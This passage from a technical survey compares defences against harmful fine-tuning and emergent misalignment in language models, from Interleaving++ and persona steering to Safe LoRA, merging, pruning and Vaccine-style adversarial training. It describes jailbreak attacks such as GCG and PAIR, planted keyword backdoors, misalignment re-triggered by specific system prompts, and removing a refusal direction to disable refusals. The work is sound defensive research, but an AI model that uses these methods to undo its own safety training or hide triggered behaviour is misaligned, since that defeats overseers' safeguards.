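Kaczér and colleagues' own method, Interleaving++, adds harmless examples to which a misaligned model would assign low probability. The candidates come from the harmless part of WildGuardMix, a public dataset of requests and answers. The method compares models using perplexity, $e^{L}$, where $L$ is the usual fine-tuning loss averaged over the tokens of an answer. An answer with a loss of 0.8 has a perplexity of about 2.2, so on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens.

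The provider calculates this loss under the original, aligned model and under several models that it has deliberately misaligned by fine-tuning them on known bad datasets. It averages the misaligned models' losses and scores each candidate by the relative gap:

$$s = \frac{\bar{L}_{\text{mis}} - L_{\text{aligned}}}{L_{\text{aligned}} + \varepsilon}$$

Suppose the aligned model's loss on an answer is 0.8 and three misaligned models have losses of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. The misaligned models' average loss is 1.2, so the score is about $0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5$. The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents very short, predictable answers from dominating the ranking. An answer with a loss of 0.01 under the aligned model and an average of 0.05 under the misaligned models would score 4 without the constant but 0.36 with $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

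Many of the top-ranked examples are refusals, because misaligned models often fail to refuse. Training on these refusals made the models' answers to ordinary questions less coherent, so Interleaving++ drops any answer with a word such as "sorry" or "cannot" in its first ten words. The provider then spreads the remaining top-ranked examples evenly through the user's data. To simulate an unfamiliar customer, Kaczér and colleagues never scored the candidates with a model trained on the dataset they were defending against. When defending against insecure code, for example, they used models trained on bad legal, medical and security advice.

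The candidates need to be scored only once. Kaczér and colleagues estimate that scoring 10,000 candidates with a 7B model takes 0.7 GPU-hours, compared with about 80 GPU-hours for 100 customer jobs of 6,000 examples each.

### Results for supervised fine-tuning

The table gives the results for the 7B model. The means cover all four bad datasets, and the last two columns show accuracy on harmless tasks, which the next section of the comparison explains.

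| Method | Misaligned, legal data | Misaligned, mean | Incoherent, mean | Bad answers in the training domain, mean | Redefined operators | Faroese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25.29% | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% | 30.0% | 41.6% |
| LDIFS | 26.75% | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% | 29.4% | 39.5% |
| KL penalty ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 2.21% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% | 0.0% | 44.6% |
| Persona steering ($\alpha = 5$) | 1.00% | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% | 34.9% | 48.8% |
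| Inoculation prompting | 16.46% | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% | 34.6% | 43.0% |
| Random safety data, 5% | 2.33% | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% | 28.5% | 40.9% |
| Interleaving++, 5% | 0.79% | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% | 36.1% | 40.3% |

LDIFS had almost no effect. Interleaving++ cut misalignment by an average of 94.3% per dataset, and persona steering cut it by 96.6%. The difference between these two is too small to matter, because every figure in the table comes from a single training run. Kaczér and colleagues report two results for the KL penalty on the legal data at the same setting, 2.21% misaligned answers in one place and 2.96% in another.

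Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge adds to the uncertainty. Repeating some of the scoring with the larger GPT-4o did not change the ranking of the methods, but the scores could shift.

Selecting the safety data, rather than choosing it at random, mainly improves coherence. When Kaczér and colleagues raised the share of safety data to 50%, an average of 26.4% of answers were incoherent with random examples, compared with 13.4% with selected examples. Misalignment was below 0.5% in both cases.

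Persona steering gave the most coherent answers of the methods that let the model learn the redefined operators, but the results depend on the steering strength. At $\alpha = 1$, the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.72% of the time, but 55% of its answers were incoherent.

The 32B model needed more safety data. Without a defence, 30.3% of its answers were misaligned on average. Interleaving++ with a 5% share of safety data reduced this to 4.5%, hardly better than the 5.2% with random data, while a 20% share reduced it to 0.8%. Inoculation prompting worked much better on this model than on the smaller one, also reducing the rate to 4.5%. Persona steering reduced it to 0.6%, but almost completely prevented the model from learning the bad advice. In-domain misalignment on the medical data, for example, fell from 64.3% to 3.2%.

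Another option for large models is to have the original model write new answers to randomly chosen safety prompts. At a 5% share, 5.1% of the 32B model's answers were still misaligned, but only 1.8% were incoherent, compared with 7.7% with Interleaving++.

### Harmless tasks and reinforcement learning

A defence can prevent emergent misalignment simply by preventing the model from learning, so Kaczér and colleagues also trained the 7B model on harmless data. One task redefines the arithmetic operators. Its first altered tier swaps addition and multiplication, so $(4 + 2) \times (4 \div 2) - 2$ equals 8 instead of 10. On this tier, plain fine-tuning scored 30% and fine-tuning with the KL penalty scored 0%. On two harder tiers, plain fine-tuning scored 34.3% and 37.7%, while fine-tuning with the KL penalty scored 1% and 0%, the same as the untrained model.

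A KL penalty makes unusual tasks harder to learn, but the complete failure is still surprising. By the single-token formula given earlier, the new answer would still have a probability of at least 0.91 with a $\lambda$ of 0.1. Some detail of the training may have made the penalty stronger than its nominal value suggests.

The other task is answering questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers that rarely appears in chat training data. The KL penalty did no harm here. The answers are phrases from a passage in the prompt, so this task probably conflicts less with what the model has already learned. Persona steering raised the score from 40.7% to 48.9% over five runs each, but Kaczér and colleagues can't explain why.

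Reinforcement learning gave a different ranking. Kaczér and colleagues trained a 3B Qwen model on school maths with GRPO, a method in which the model writes several answers to each question and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Averaged over three runs, accuracy was as follows:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.3% |
| GRPO alone | 90.7% |
| GRPO + 5% safety data | 91.3% |
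| GRPO + inoculation prompting | 91.0% |
| GRPO + KL penalty, strength 0.1 | 87.7% |
| GRPO + KL penalty, strength 1 | 61.3% |
| GRPO + persona steering, $\alpha = 1$ | 66.0% |
| GRPO + persona steering, $\alpha = 5$ | 38.3% |

Persona steering prevented the model from learning during reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning the data supplies the correct answers, but in reinforcement learning the model has to produce them itself while the evil vector is steering it. Rewards collapsed, so training had little to reinforce. The experiment used only harmless data, so it shows which defences allow a model to learn, but not how well they prevent misalignment under reinforcement learning.

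### Side effects on refusals

Persona steering can also change how readily a model refuses requests, even when it targets a different trait. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (November 2026) fine-tuned three chat models on data that taught them to flatter users or make up facts, and steered with the vector for the trait being taught. Accuracy on a standard knowledge test varied by at most 2.1 points within each set of runs.

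The vector for made-up facts sharply reduced compliance with harmful requests. On HarmBench, Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, although the model still made up facts most of the time. Much of this drop may only reverse damage from the fine-tuning data. The flattery vector had smaller and less consistent effects. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate from 8.2% to 11.9%, and on another test it raised a 14B Qwen model's compliance with unsafe prompts from 42% to 59%. These are also single runs, and Tang and colleagues didn't test the evil vector. Even so, a provider who uses steering should test refusals separately.

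Interleaving++ has a more obvious gap. It deliberately removes refusals from the safety data, so it may do little to keep a model refusing harmful requests. A provider concerned about both problems should add a separate set of refusals or one of the feature penalties that protect refusals.

### Misalignment that returns near the training data

A model can give few misaligned answers to general questions and still be misaligned in certain contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat. Under 0.4% of its answers to the usual questions were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3% when the system prompt told the model to format its answer as a Python string, as in code. Since four times as much harmless data as bad data didn't prevent this, adding 5% safety data probably wouldn't either. Kaczér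 and colleagues took their general questions from an earlier study of insecure code, so those questions may miss misalignment that appears only when a prompt touches on legal or medical topics.

Inoculation prompting has the same weakness, and the inoculation prompt itself can trigger misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. When they used this prompt again at test time, 21.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, or 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself. In another of their experiments, harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought out misalignment in models inoculated against the effects of training on insecure code. Tan and colleagues had already seen something similar with prompts that mentioned insecure code.

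*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes a stratified version of inoculation. In all 36 comparisons using prompts that didn't ask for the unwanted trait, the trait appeared less often with this version than with standard inoculation.

A provider can look for such triggers by testing the finished model with the system prompts, layout and subject matter of the user's data. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts whose activations were closer to those of the inoculation prompt brought back more of the suppressed behaviour. This closeness predicted a prompt's effect better than the similarity of the texts did, so a provider could use it to choose further test prompts.

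### Which method to use

For most supervised jobs, Interleaving++ is a sensible default because it interferes least with what the customer wants the model to learn. Whether another method would be better depends on the task and on how much incoherence the provider can accept.

| Situation | First choice | Avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on ordinary customer data | Interleaving++ at 5%, or 20% for larger models | LDIFS on the user's data |
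| Incoherent answers are costly, and the task resembles what the model already does | KL penalty, starting near 0.1 | Large shares of random safety data |
| The task contradicts the model's habits, as with new notation or changed rules | Interleaving++, or persona steering if coherence matters more | KL penalty |
| Reinforcement learning | Batches of safety data between the reinforcement batches | Persona steering |
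| The provider can edit the data but not the training software | Interleaving++, with inoculation prompting as a cheaper alternative | Any inoculation prompt that fails to elicit the behaviour |
| The data itself may teach bad advice | Data screening, then persona steering or a KL penalty | Relying on safety data alone |

The last row reverses Kaczér and colleagues' criterion. On the legal data, persona steering cut bad answers in the training domain from 22.7% to 3.9%, which they count as a drawback. A provider that would have to serve that legal advice to the public may consider the reduction a benefit, though steering might also weaken what a model learns from unusual but legitimate data.

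### Repair by projection: Safe LoRA

A provider can also leave training alone and change the weights of the finished model. Safe LoRA does this by comparing each layer's update with the changes that safety training originally made. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, subtract the weights of the base model from those of the safety-trained chat model to get a matrix $V$ for each layer. They use it to build a projection:

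$$V = W_{\text{chat}} - W_{\text{base}}, \qquad C = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$$

If the cosine similarity between a layer's LoRA update $\Delta W$ and its projection $C\,\Delta W$ falls below a threshold $\tau$, the provider replaces the update with the projection. Otherwise, the layer stays as it is.

Suppose $V$ has a single column, $(3, 4)$. Then

$$C = \frac{1}{25}\begin{pmatrix} 9 & 12 \\ 12 & 16 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}$$

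An update of $(2, 1)$ projects to $(1.2, 1.6)$, with a cosine similarity of 0.89. This is above the threshold $\tau = 0.35$, so the provider keeps the original update. An update of $(2, -1)$ projects to $(0.24, 0.32)$, with a similarity of 0.18. This is below the threshold, so the provider replaces the update with its projection, which removes most of its effect.

Many real weight matrices are square, and if $V$ is square and invertible, $C$ is the identity matrix and the projection changes nothing. Hsu and colleagues report good results even with the exact formula, so presumably $V$ was not invertible or rounding errors affected the result. By default they use a faster approximation, $VV^\top / \lVert V \rVert_F$, where $\lVert V \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This also rescales the update. In the one-column example, it multiplies the true projection by the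 length of $V$, so with $V = (0.03, 0.04)$ only 5% of the projection would remain. Safe LoRA may therefore work largely by deleting the fine-tuning in the layers it selects.

Hsu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and then projected every layer. The repaired model's attack success rate was 3.03%, the same as the original model's, and it scored 6.34 on a test of general conversation, compared with 6.31 for the original.

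Deleting the updates to a few layers can still be useful. After training on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples, Llama-2 complied with 45.5% of harmful requests. Projecting the updates in about 11% of its layers reduced this to 8.8% and lowered the summary score only from 50.7 to 49.8. Llama-3-8B needed projection in about 35% of its layers, and its compliance fell by less, from 20.6% to 10.3%. These rates come from searching the models' responses for refusal phrases. Wang and colleagues' tests showed that the method can also fail completely on other models.

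### Repair by merging

Merging averages the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, use the formula

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\gamma)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \gamma\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}$$

with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. With LoRA, this is the same as multiplying the adapter $BA$ by $\gamma$, so a provider can try ten values without training or storing another model. Farn and colleagues tested three chat models on reasoning, medical dialogue, coding and the use of software tools. Merging often brought the attack success rate close to the original model's while keeping or improving task performance. They trained only on harmless data, though, and contaminated data may be harder to repair this way, since a model can learn to comply with harmful requests from a small change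 in weights.

Merging every layer by the same amount can also cost a lot of accuracy. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, propose a more selective method. They find suspect layers with Safe LoRA's similarity test and average only those with the matching layers of a second adapter, which they train on a few hundred to a few thousand safety examples. Their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training on school maths show how differently the repairs perform:

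| Model | Maths accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 54.6% | 14.2% |
| Fine-tuned, no repair | 77.0% | 22.1% |
| Safety examples mixed into training | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| Safe LoRA | 78.1% | 19.4% |
| Whole-model merging | 65.7% | 17.7% |
| SafeMERGE | 78.4% | 10.1% |

Safe LoRA preserved accuracy but removed only about a third of the added harm. Whole-model merging removed a little more than half but lost half of what the model had learned. SafeMERGE did best in a test by its own developers and was the only one of these repairs to make the model safer than it had been before fine-tuning, probably because of its safety-trained adapter. But simply mixing in safety examples during training did nearly as well.

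The similarity test matters more than the averaging. When Djuhera and colleagues chose layers by how far the weights had moved, ignoring direction, Llama-3.1-8B's maths accuracy fell to 42.1%, compared with 78.5% for the standard method. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that the total distance weights move is a poor guide to safety.

### Repair by pruning: Antidote

Pruning sets some of the model's weights to zero. Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*, run the fine-tuned model on a set of harmful examples $\mathcal{D}$ and score each weight $w_j$ by its size and the strength of its input:

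$$\text{score}_j = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{X \in \mathcal{D}} |w_j| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

where $X_j$ is the activation that the weight multiplies. Suppose three weights are 0.5, −2 and 0.1, and their inputs on harmful text have average sizes of 4, 0.5 and 10. The scores are 2, 1 and 1, so pruning the top third removes the first weight, although the second is four times as large.

The repair adds only about 2% to the total time for safety training and fine-tuning, but its effect is weak. On Llama2-7B trained on film reviews with various shares of harmful data, it lowered the average harmful score from 73.5 to 60.9 and accuracy from 95.0% to 93.1%. On maths, accuracy fell from 21.9% to 16.1%. Pruning more weights soon reduces accuracy sharply. With 10% of the weights pruned, the harmful score on the film-review task was 64.6 and accuracy was 93.4%. With 25% pruned, the score was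 still 57.0 and accuracy had dropped to 80.1%.

Pruning probably fails because the weights most active on harmful text are also important for ordinary tasks. When Huang and colleagues computed the scores on harmless data instead, the average harmful score after pruning was 68.5, against 67.4 with harmful data. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from damaging the model in general, and very little from finding the weights responsible for harm. Pruning also gave no benefit when the fine-tuning data was clean: the harmful score was 52.9 with pruning and 52.3 without.

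Earlier research found that models partly represent refusal as a single direction in their activations, and that removing this direction from the weights disables refusals. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes doing the reverse by writing the original model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned weights.

### When to repair

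Repair makes most sense when the provider can't rerun the training, for example because a customer has brought a finished adapter or the original data is gone. It can also help when a task needs a high learning rate, which weakens defences that act during training. In Huang and colleagues' maths tests, raising the learning rate from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-3}$ increased Lisa's harmful score from 64.4 to 77.3 and LDIFS's from 59.0 to 78.5, while Antidote's rose only from 65.6 to 68.8. LDIFS's score was low at the smaller rate partly because the method prevented learning, and its maths accuracy there was 5.4%.

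If the data is still available, training again with a better defence is usually safer than repairing the model. A provider who repairs a model could start by scaling the LoRA adapter down, since this takes almost no effort, and then try selective merging if performance on the task drops too much. Safe LoRA requires the base model's weights from before safety training, which developers of open models don't always publish. Merging with the original model can't make the fine-tuned model refuse anything that the original would have answered.

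Every repaired model needs new tests of both refusals and the user's task, including tests that imitate the training data. To repair a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned it further on 10,000 harmless conversations. Its misaligned answers to ordinary questions almost disappeared, but with the Python-string prompt it still gave them 0.41% of the time, mostly on two of the eight questions.

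## Adversarial training with small perturbations of internal activations

Penalties on drift apply during a customer's fine-tuning job, and repair comes afterwards. A developer can also prepare the model before any customer data arrives, by training it to keep refusing even when its internal activations are perturbed. This is a form of adversarial training, in which the training software looks for a change that makes the model fail, then trains the model to succeed despite it. Most research of this kind is meant to stop jailbreak prompts, but Vaccine and its successor T-Vaccine are designed to protect against harmful fine-tuning.

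### The min-max objective

Write $f_\theta(x)$ for the model's features at some layer when it reads a harmful request $x$, $g_\theta$ for the rest of the model, and $y$ for a refusal. The developer adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the features and solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

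The inner loop searches for the perturbation of norm at most $\epsilon$ that makes the refusal least probable. The outer loop then changes the weights so that the refusal is probable despite this perturbation.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a language model. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name goes uphill here:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\!\left(\delta_t + \alpha \, \frac{\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L}}{\lVert \nabla_\delta \mathcal{L} \rVert}\right)$$

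Each step has length $\alpha$ and points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If the resulting perturbation is longer than $\epsilon$, the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ shrinks it to length $\epsilon$.

Suppose there are only two activations, the gradient is $(3, 4)$ everywhere, the step length is 0.5 and the size limit is 0.8. The gradient has length 5, so the first step gives $\delta = (0.3, 0.4)$. The second gives $(0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1, and the projection shrinks it to $(0.48, 0.64)$. The loss has then risen by $3 \times 0.48 + 4 \times 0.64 = 4$. With 4,096 activations and a gradient still of length 5, random noise of length 0.8 would typically change the loss by only about 0.06, because its cosine similarity with the gradient is typically about 1/64.

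In this example, a single step of 0.8 would have worked just as well. Taking several steps helps only when the gradient changes between them, as it does in a real model.

The attack above is untargeted because it is only meant to make the refusal less probable. A targeted attack is meant to make a particular harmful answer more probable, so each step goes down the gradient of that answer's loss.

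### Why perturb activations and not words

Adversarial text matches what an attacker who writes prompts can do, but finding it takes much more computation than perturbing embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. Text is discrete, so when a gradient indicates how to shift a token's embedding, the shifted vector usually matches no real token. The training software would have to try many substitutions and run the model on each. R2D2, an earlier method, does this with a search called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which adds a string of odd-looking tokens to the prompt. It needs 2,570 passes through the model to update one adversarial prompt, whereas ten PGD steps on the embeddings need 20.

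Perturbing activations also covers more than known attacks. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) aim to fix failures for which the developer has no example. A perturbation inside the model may trigger a harmful behaviour directly, even if nobody has found the prompt that does so. However, some perturbed states could never arise from a real prompt, so part of the training may address problems that don't exist.

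### One training step

Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, call their method continuous adversarial training (CAT). It perturbs the token embeddings of harmful requests, and one update goes as follows:

1. Draw 56 ordinary requests with helpful answers and 8 harmful requests. Each harmful request comes with both a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\hat{y}$.
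2. Hold the weights fixed and take ten PGD steps on each harmful request to make $\hat{y}$ more probable, keeping every token's perturbation within the size limit.
3. Run the model on the perturbed requests and compute how probable $y$ and $\hat{y}$ are.
4. Run the model on the ordinary requests, without perturbations, and compute the usual fine-tuning loss.
5. Combine the losses, update the weights and discard the perturbations.

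The combined loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log p_\theta(y \mid x + \delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x + \delta) - \log p_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)$$

where $x_u$ and $y_u$ are an ordinary request and its answer. The middle term has no lower limit, because the logarithm keeps falling as the harmful answer approaches zero probability. In early experiments this term took over and the models stopped answering harmless requests, so Xhonneux and colleagues added a cutoff beyond which it has almost no further influence.

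### Clean and adversarial examples in one batch

The practice of mixing the two kinds of example comes from image recognition. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained a large image classifier in batches of $m = 32$ and replaced $k$ of the images in each batch with adversarial versions. Their loss gives each adversarial image a weight of $\lambda$:

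$$\frac{1}{(m-k) + \lambda k}\left(\sum_{\text{clean}} \mathcal{L}_i + \lambda \sum_{\text{adversarial}} \mathcal{L}_i\right)$$

They chose $k = 16$ and $\lambda = 0.3$, so the adversarial images were half of each batch but had only 23% of the weight.

| Adversarial images per batch of 32 | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on adversarial images (largest size) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.2% | 29.7% |
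| 4 | 78.3% | 65.8% |
| 16 | 77.6% | 75.4% |
| 32 | 76.3% | 75.8% |

The classifier had little resistance when trained without adversarial images. Putting four in the batch gave most of the benefit. Training on batches of only adversarial images lowered accuracy on clean images and gained almost nothing in return.

Kurakin and colleagues mixed clean and adversarial images within each batch because their network used batch normalisation, which rescales activations by their average and spread across the batch. They found that it worked well only when every batch contained both kinds of image. Language models normalise each token separately, so this reason doesn't apply to them, but mixing still lets every update balance refusals against helpfulness.

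Training a language model on batches of only ordinary or only harmful requests does more damage than losing a point or two of accuracy. With only ordinary requests, the model gets no practice at refusing under attack, and fine-tuning on helpful answers alone can weaken its refusals. The model learns to always refuse if every request is harmful, and R2D2's training needed ordinary data to prevent this.

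The ordinary training data should include harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones, as it should when a provider mixes safety examples into a customer's fine-tuning job. A good ratio of ordinary to harmful requests isn't enough. R2D2 used seven ordinary requests for every harmful one, as CAT did, but a Zephyr model trained with R2D2 answered only 42.5% of 40 harmless requests such as "Tell me a story". Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that nearly all the harmful training requests were commands. The model had partly learned to refuse commands, and it would explain how to build a bomb if the user asked politely. Their own Zephyr model answered 99% of the harmless requests, but it still refused 217 of 5,700 exam questions, compared with 308 for the R2D2 model and none for the original model.

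Xhonneux and colleagues also tried a variant, CAPO, that replaces the ordinary data with a comparison to the original model. CAPO rewards the model for increasing its preference for the refusal over the harmful answer by a fixed margin relative to the original model. Because the margin is fixed, the model gains nothing by exceeding it and refusing everything.

### Resistance to adversarial prompts

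Xhonneux and colleagues tested their models on 40 harmful requests with two kinds of attack. GCG searches for a string of tokens to add to the request, and PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request repeatedly.

| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | Conversation score (of 10) | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, original | 70% | 27.5% | 5.76 | 100% |
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 5% | 15% | 4.64 | 100% |
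| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 17.5% | 12.5% | 4.58 | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini, original | 25% | 40% | 8.14 | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 5% | 40% | 7.39 | 65% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 7.53 | 90% |
| Mistral 7B, original | 87.5% | 90% | 6.74 | 100% |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 5.81 | 100% |

Training against perturbed embeddings clearly improved robustness to GCG, which uses real tokens. It improved robustness less reliably to PAIR, whose rewritten requests may lie far from the originals. Conversation quality fell in every case. The perturbations matter, because training Gemma with CAPO's loss but no attack lowered GCG's success rate by only 2.5 points, a difference of one request.

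Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs features deeper in the model. Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat, each a keyword that triggers a memorised string. They then trained the model on harmless text while applying untargeted attacks to the fourth of its 32 layers. LAT removed these backdoors better than perturbing the embeddings did when the harmless text came from one dataset, but worse when it came from another. Some runs made the backdoors stronger. Casper and colleagues measured only the model's loss on various texts and didn't test jailbreaks.

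Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, switched to targeted attacks. They perturbed four layers spread evenly through the model, each with its own size limit, and only at the prompt's tokens. For Llama-3-8B, they combined this with embedding perturbations and a KL penalty on ordinary data. GCG's success rate was 19.7% on the original model, 3.9% after refusal training without perturbations and 0.9% after refusal training with them. When the tester wrote the first words of a harmful answer, the rates were 48.8%, 13.5% and 6.8%. Refusal training alone accounted for most of the improvement on both tests, but it raised PAIR's success rate from 8.9% to 14.3%. Adding the perturbations lowered that rate to 3.3%. The model trained with perturbations scored 2.5 points lower than the original on a standard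 exam of general knowledge.

Targeting also helped with backdoors. Sheshadri and colleagues trained five models with hidden triggers to prefer harmless answers, without using the triggers. A reward model gave safer answers higher scores. In one case, the average score on triggered prompts rose from −12.9 to −8.7 after ordinary preference training and to 2.7 with LAT. A provider that suspects a hidden trigger in a customer's finished model could try the same method, but relying on it would be risky because some backdoors got worse in Casper and colleagues' experiments.

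None of these tests changes the weights after training, so a model that withstands every prompt in them could still stop refusing harmful requests after a few gradient steps of fine-tuning.

### Vaccine: from features to fine-tuning

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, applied the same idea to harmful fine-tuning. Suppose a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, and fine-tuning adds $\Delta W$. The output becomes

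$$(W + \Delta W)x = Wx + \Delta W x$$

so for any given input, the change in the weights has the same effect as adding a perturbation $\Delta W x$ to the layer's output. If the model already keeps its refusals under such perturbations, it may keep them when a customer's data changes the weights.

Vaccine runs during safety training and uses only harmful requests with safe answers. For each batch, a first pass finds the gradient of the loss with respect to the features $e_l$ of every layer $l$. The method takes one untargeted step,

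$$\delta_l = \rho \, \frac{\nabla_{e_l} \mathcal{L}}{\lVert (\nabla_{e_1} \mathcal{L}, \dots, \nabla_{e_L} \mathcal{L}) \rVert}$$

and a second pass, with all the perturbations in place, supplies the gradient for the weight update. The layers share a single size limit $\rho$. If a model had two layers whose gradients had lengths 3 and 4, a limit of 2 would give them perturbations of length 1.2 and 1.6. Training takes about twice as long, but only once, since every customer starts from the same prepared model.

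Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama2-7B on 1,000 examples of film reviews and harmful answers:

| Harmful ratio | Harmful score, ordinary safety training | Harmful score, Vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.6 | 42.4 |
| 5% | 52.6 | 42.8 |
| 10% | 55.2 | 48.2 |
| 20% | 60.0 | 56.6 |

The benefit was largest at 5% and had mostly gone by 20%. Accuracy on the reviews was up to 1.8 points lower than with ordinary safety training, except at 20%, where it was slightly higher. The harmful scores are high throughout because the safety training was weak. The Vaccine model had a harmful score of 43.8 before any fine-tuning.

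### T-Vaccine: choosing the layers

Vaccine perturbs every layer, but perturbing fewer can work better. In *Targeted Vaccine*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) varied how many of Llama2-7B's layers they perturbed, starting from the first. After fine-tuning on data that was 10% harmful, the harmful score was 14.60 with about 20 layers perturbed and 23.75 with all 32.

Liu and colleagues' method, T-Vaccine, automatically chooses which layers to perturb. It runs the model on harmful answers, measures the length of the loss gradient at each layer, and samples layers with probability proportional to that length. If three layers had gradients of length 6, 3 and 1, their probabilities would be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At each step, T-Vaccine samples eight layers, perturbs and trains those, and freezes the rest. It remeasures the gradients from time to time. Unlike Vaccine, it needs some harmful answers,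 and Liu and colleagues used 200.

| Harmful ratio | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine | T-Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 5% | 14.4 | 9.2 | 4.4 |
| 10% | 30.9 | 23.8 | 15.0 |
| 20% | 71.9 | 45.7 | 30.3 |
| 40% | 79.2 | 59.9 | 48.3 |

These harmful scores aren't comparable with those in the original Vaccine experiments, because Liu and colleagues used different safety data and their models started out far safer. How safe a model is at the start can affect how effective the same method appears.

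T-Vaccine beat Vaccine at every harmful ratio, but perturbing the first 20 layers did as well as sampling layers (harmful scores of 14.60 and 14.97 at a 10% ratio). Sampling mainly saves memory, because frozen layers need less of it, and this lets a 7B model fit on a 24 GB consumer graphics card. T-Vaccine's benefit also depends on the model. For Qwen2-7B, the harmful score after the same fine-tuning was 2.6 with ordinary safety training and 2.4 with T-Vaccine.

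### Small perturbations and thousands of updates

The argument behind Vaccine is sound but limited. For any one input, every change to a model's layers is exactly equivalent to adding some perturbation to each layer's output. If safety training had made the loss on a refusal low for every combination of perturbations up to a total size of $\rho$, fine-tuning could not raise that loss much unless its equivalent perturbations on that prompt exceeded $\rho$ in total, regardless of the number of updates.

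The attack used in training is in one respect harder to withstand than fine-tuning, because its perturbation is tailored to each example, while fine-tuning makes a single change to the weights that has to work for all its data.

Fine-tuning does not limit how far the features can move. If each update moves them by 0.001 in a random direction, 4,000 updates move them by about 0.06 in total. If the updates all push in the same direction, as they may when every harmful example trains the model to comply, the total is 4, well past a perturbation limit of 2. Nothing in Vaccine makes harmful examples harder to learn, so the updates continue for as long as they lower the customer's loss.

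The training also doesn't achieve the guarantee it aims for. Vaccine tests one perturbation per batch, found in one step, and other perturbations of the same size may do more damage. It also tries to keep the loss low only on its own safety examples, which doesn't ensure that the model will refuse new harmful requests. When Huang and colleagues raised the perturbation size $\rho$ from 0.01 to 1, the loss on the safety examples after fine-tuning fell from 0.044 to 0.008, but the harmful score was 54.4 at both values.

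There is even less reason to expect CAT and LAT to protect against fine-tuning. Perturbing the embeddings or one layer's activations can't represent a change in the weights of later layers. Those weights determine how the model uses its features, and adversarial training at an earlier layer relies on them staying the same.

The experiments are consistent with partial, temporary protection. With 5% harmful data, Vaccine's harmful score was 41.4 after fine-tuning on 500 examples (about 2,000 updates) and 55.4 after 2,500 examples (about 10,000 updates). Ordinary safety training gave 49.6 and 61.4. After fine-tuning on school maths, which took about 50,000 updates, the harmful score was 65.0 with Vaccine and 68.4 with ordinary safety training in one set of runs, and 69.4 and 77.6 in another. Vaccine still helped, but it didn't prevent most of the added harm. Lu and colleagues also found only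 a small benefit from Vaccine when they compared defences.

The only evidence on LAT comes from a very small attack. Sheshadri and colleagues added LAT to methods that remove knowledge of biology and hacking, which a later section covers. They then trained each model 20 times on the same two examples. This training closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model's test scores without LAT and 59.9% with it.

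The fine-tuning tests of Vaccine and T-Vaccine all used LoRA with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. This is a reasonable model of a fine-tuning service that controls the settings, but someone with open weights could choose a higher rate and train for longer. The next section covers methods that perturb the weights, which simulates fine-tuning more directly.

### A cheaper inner loop

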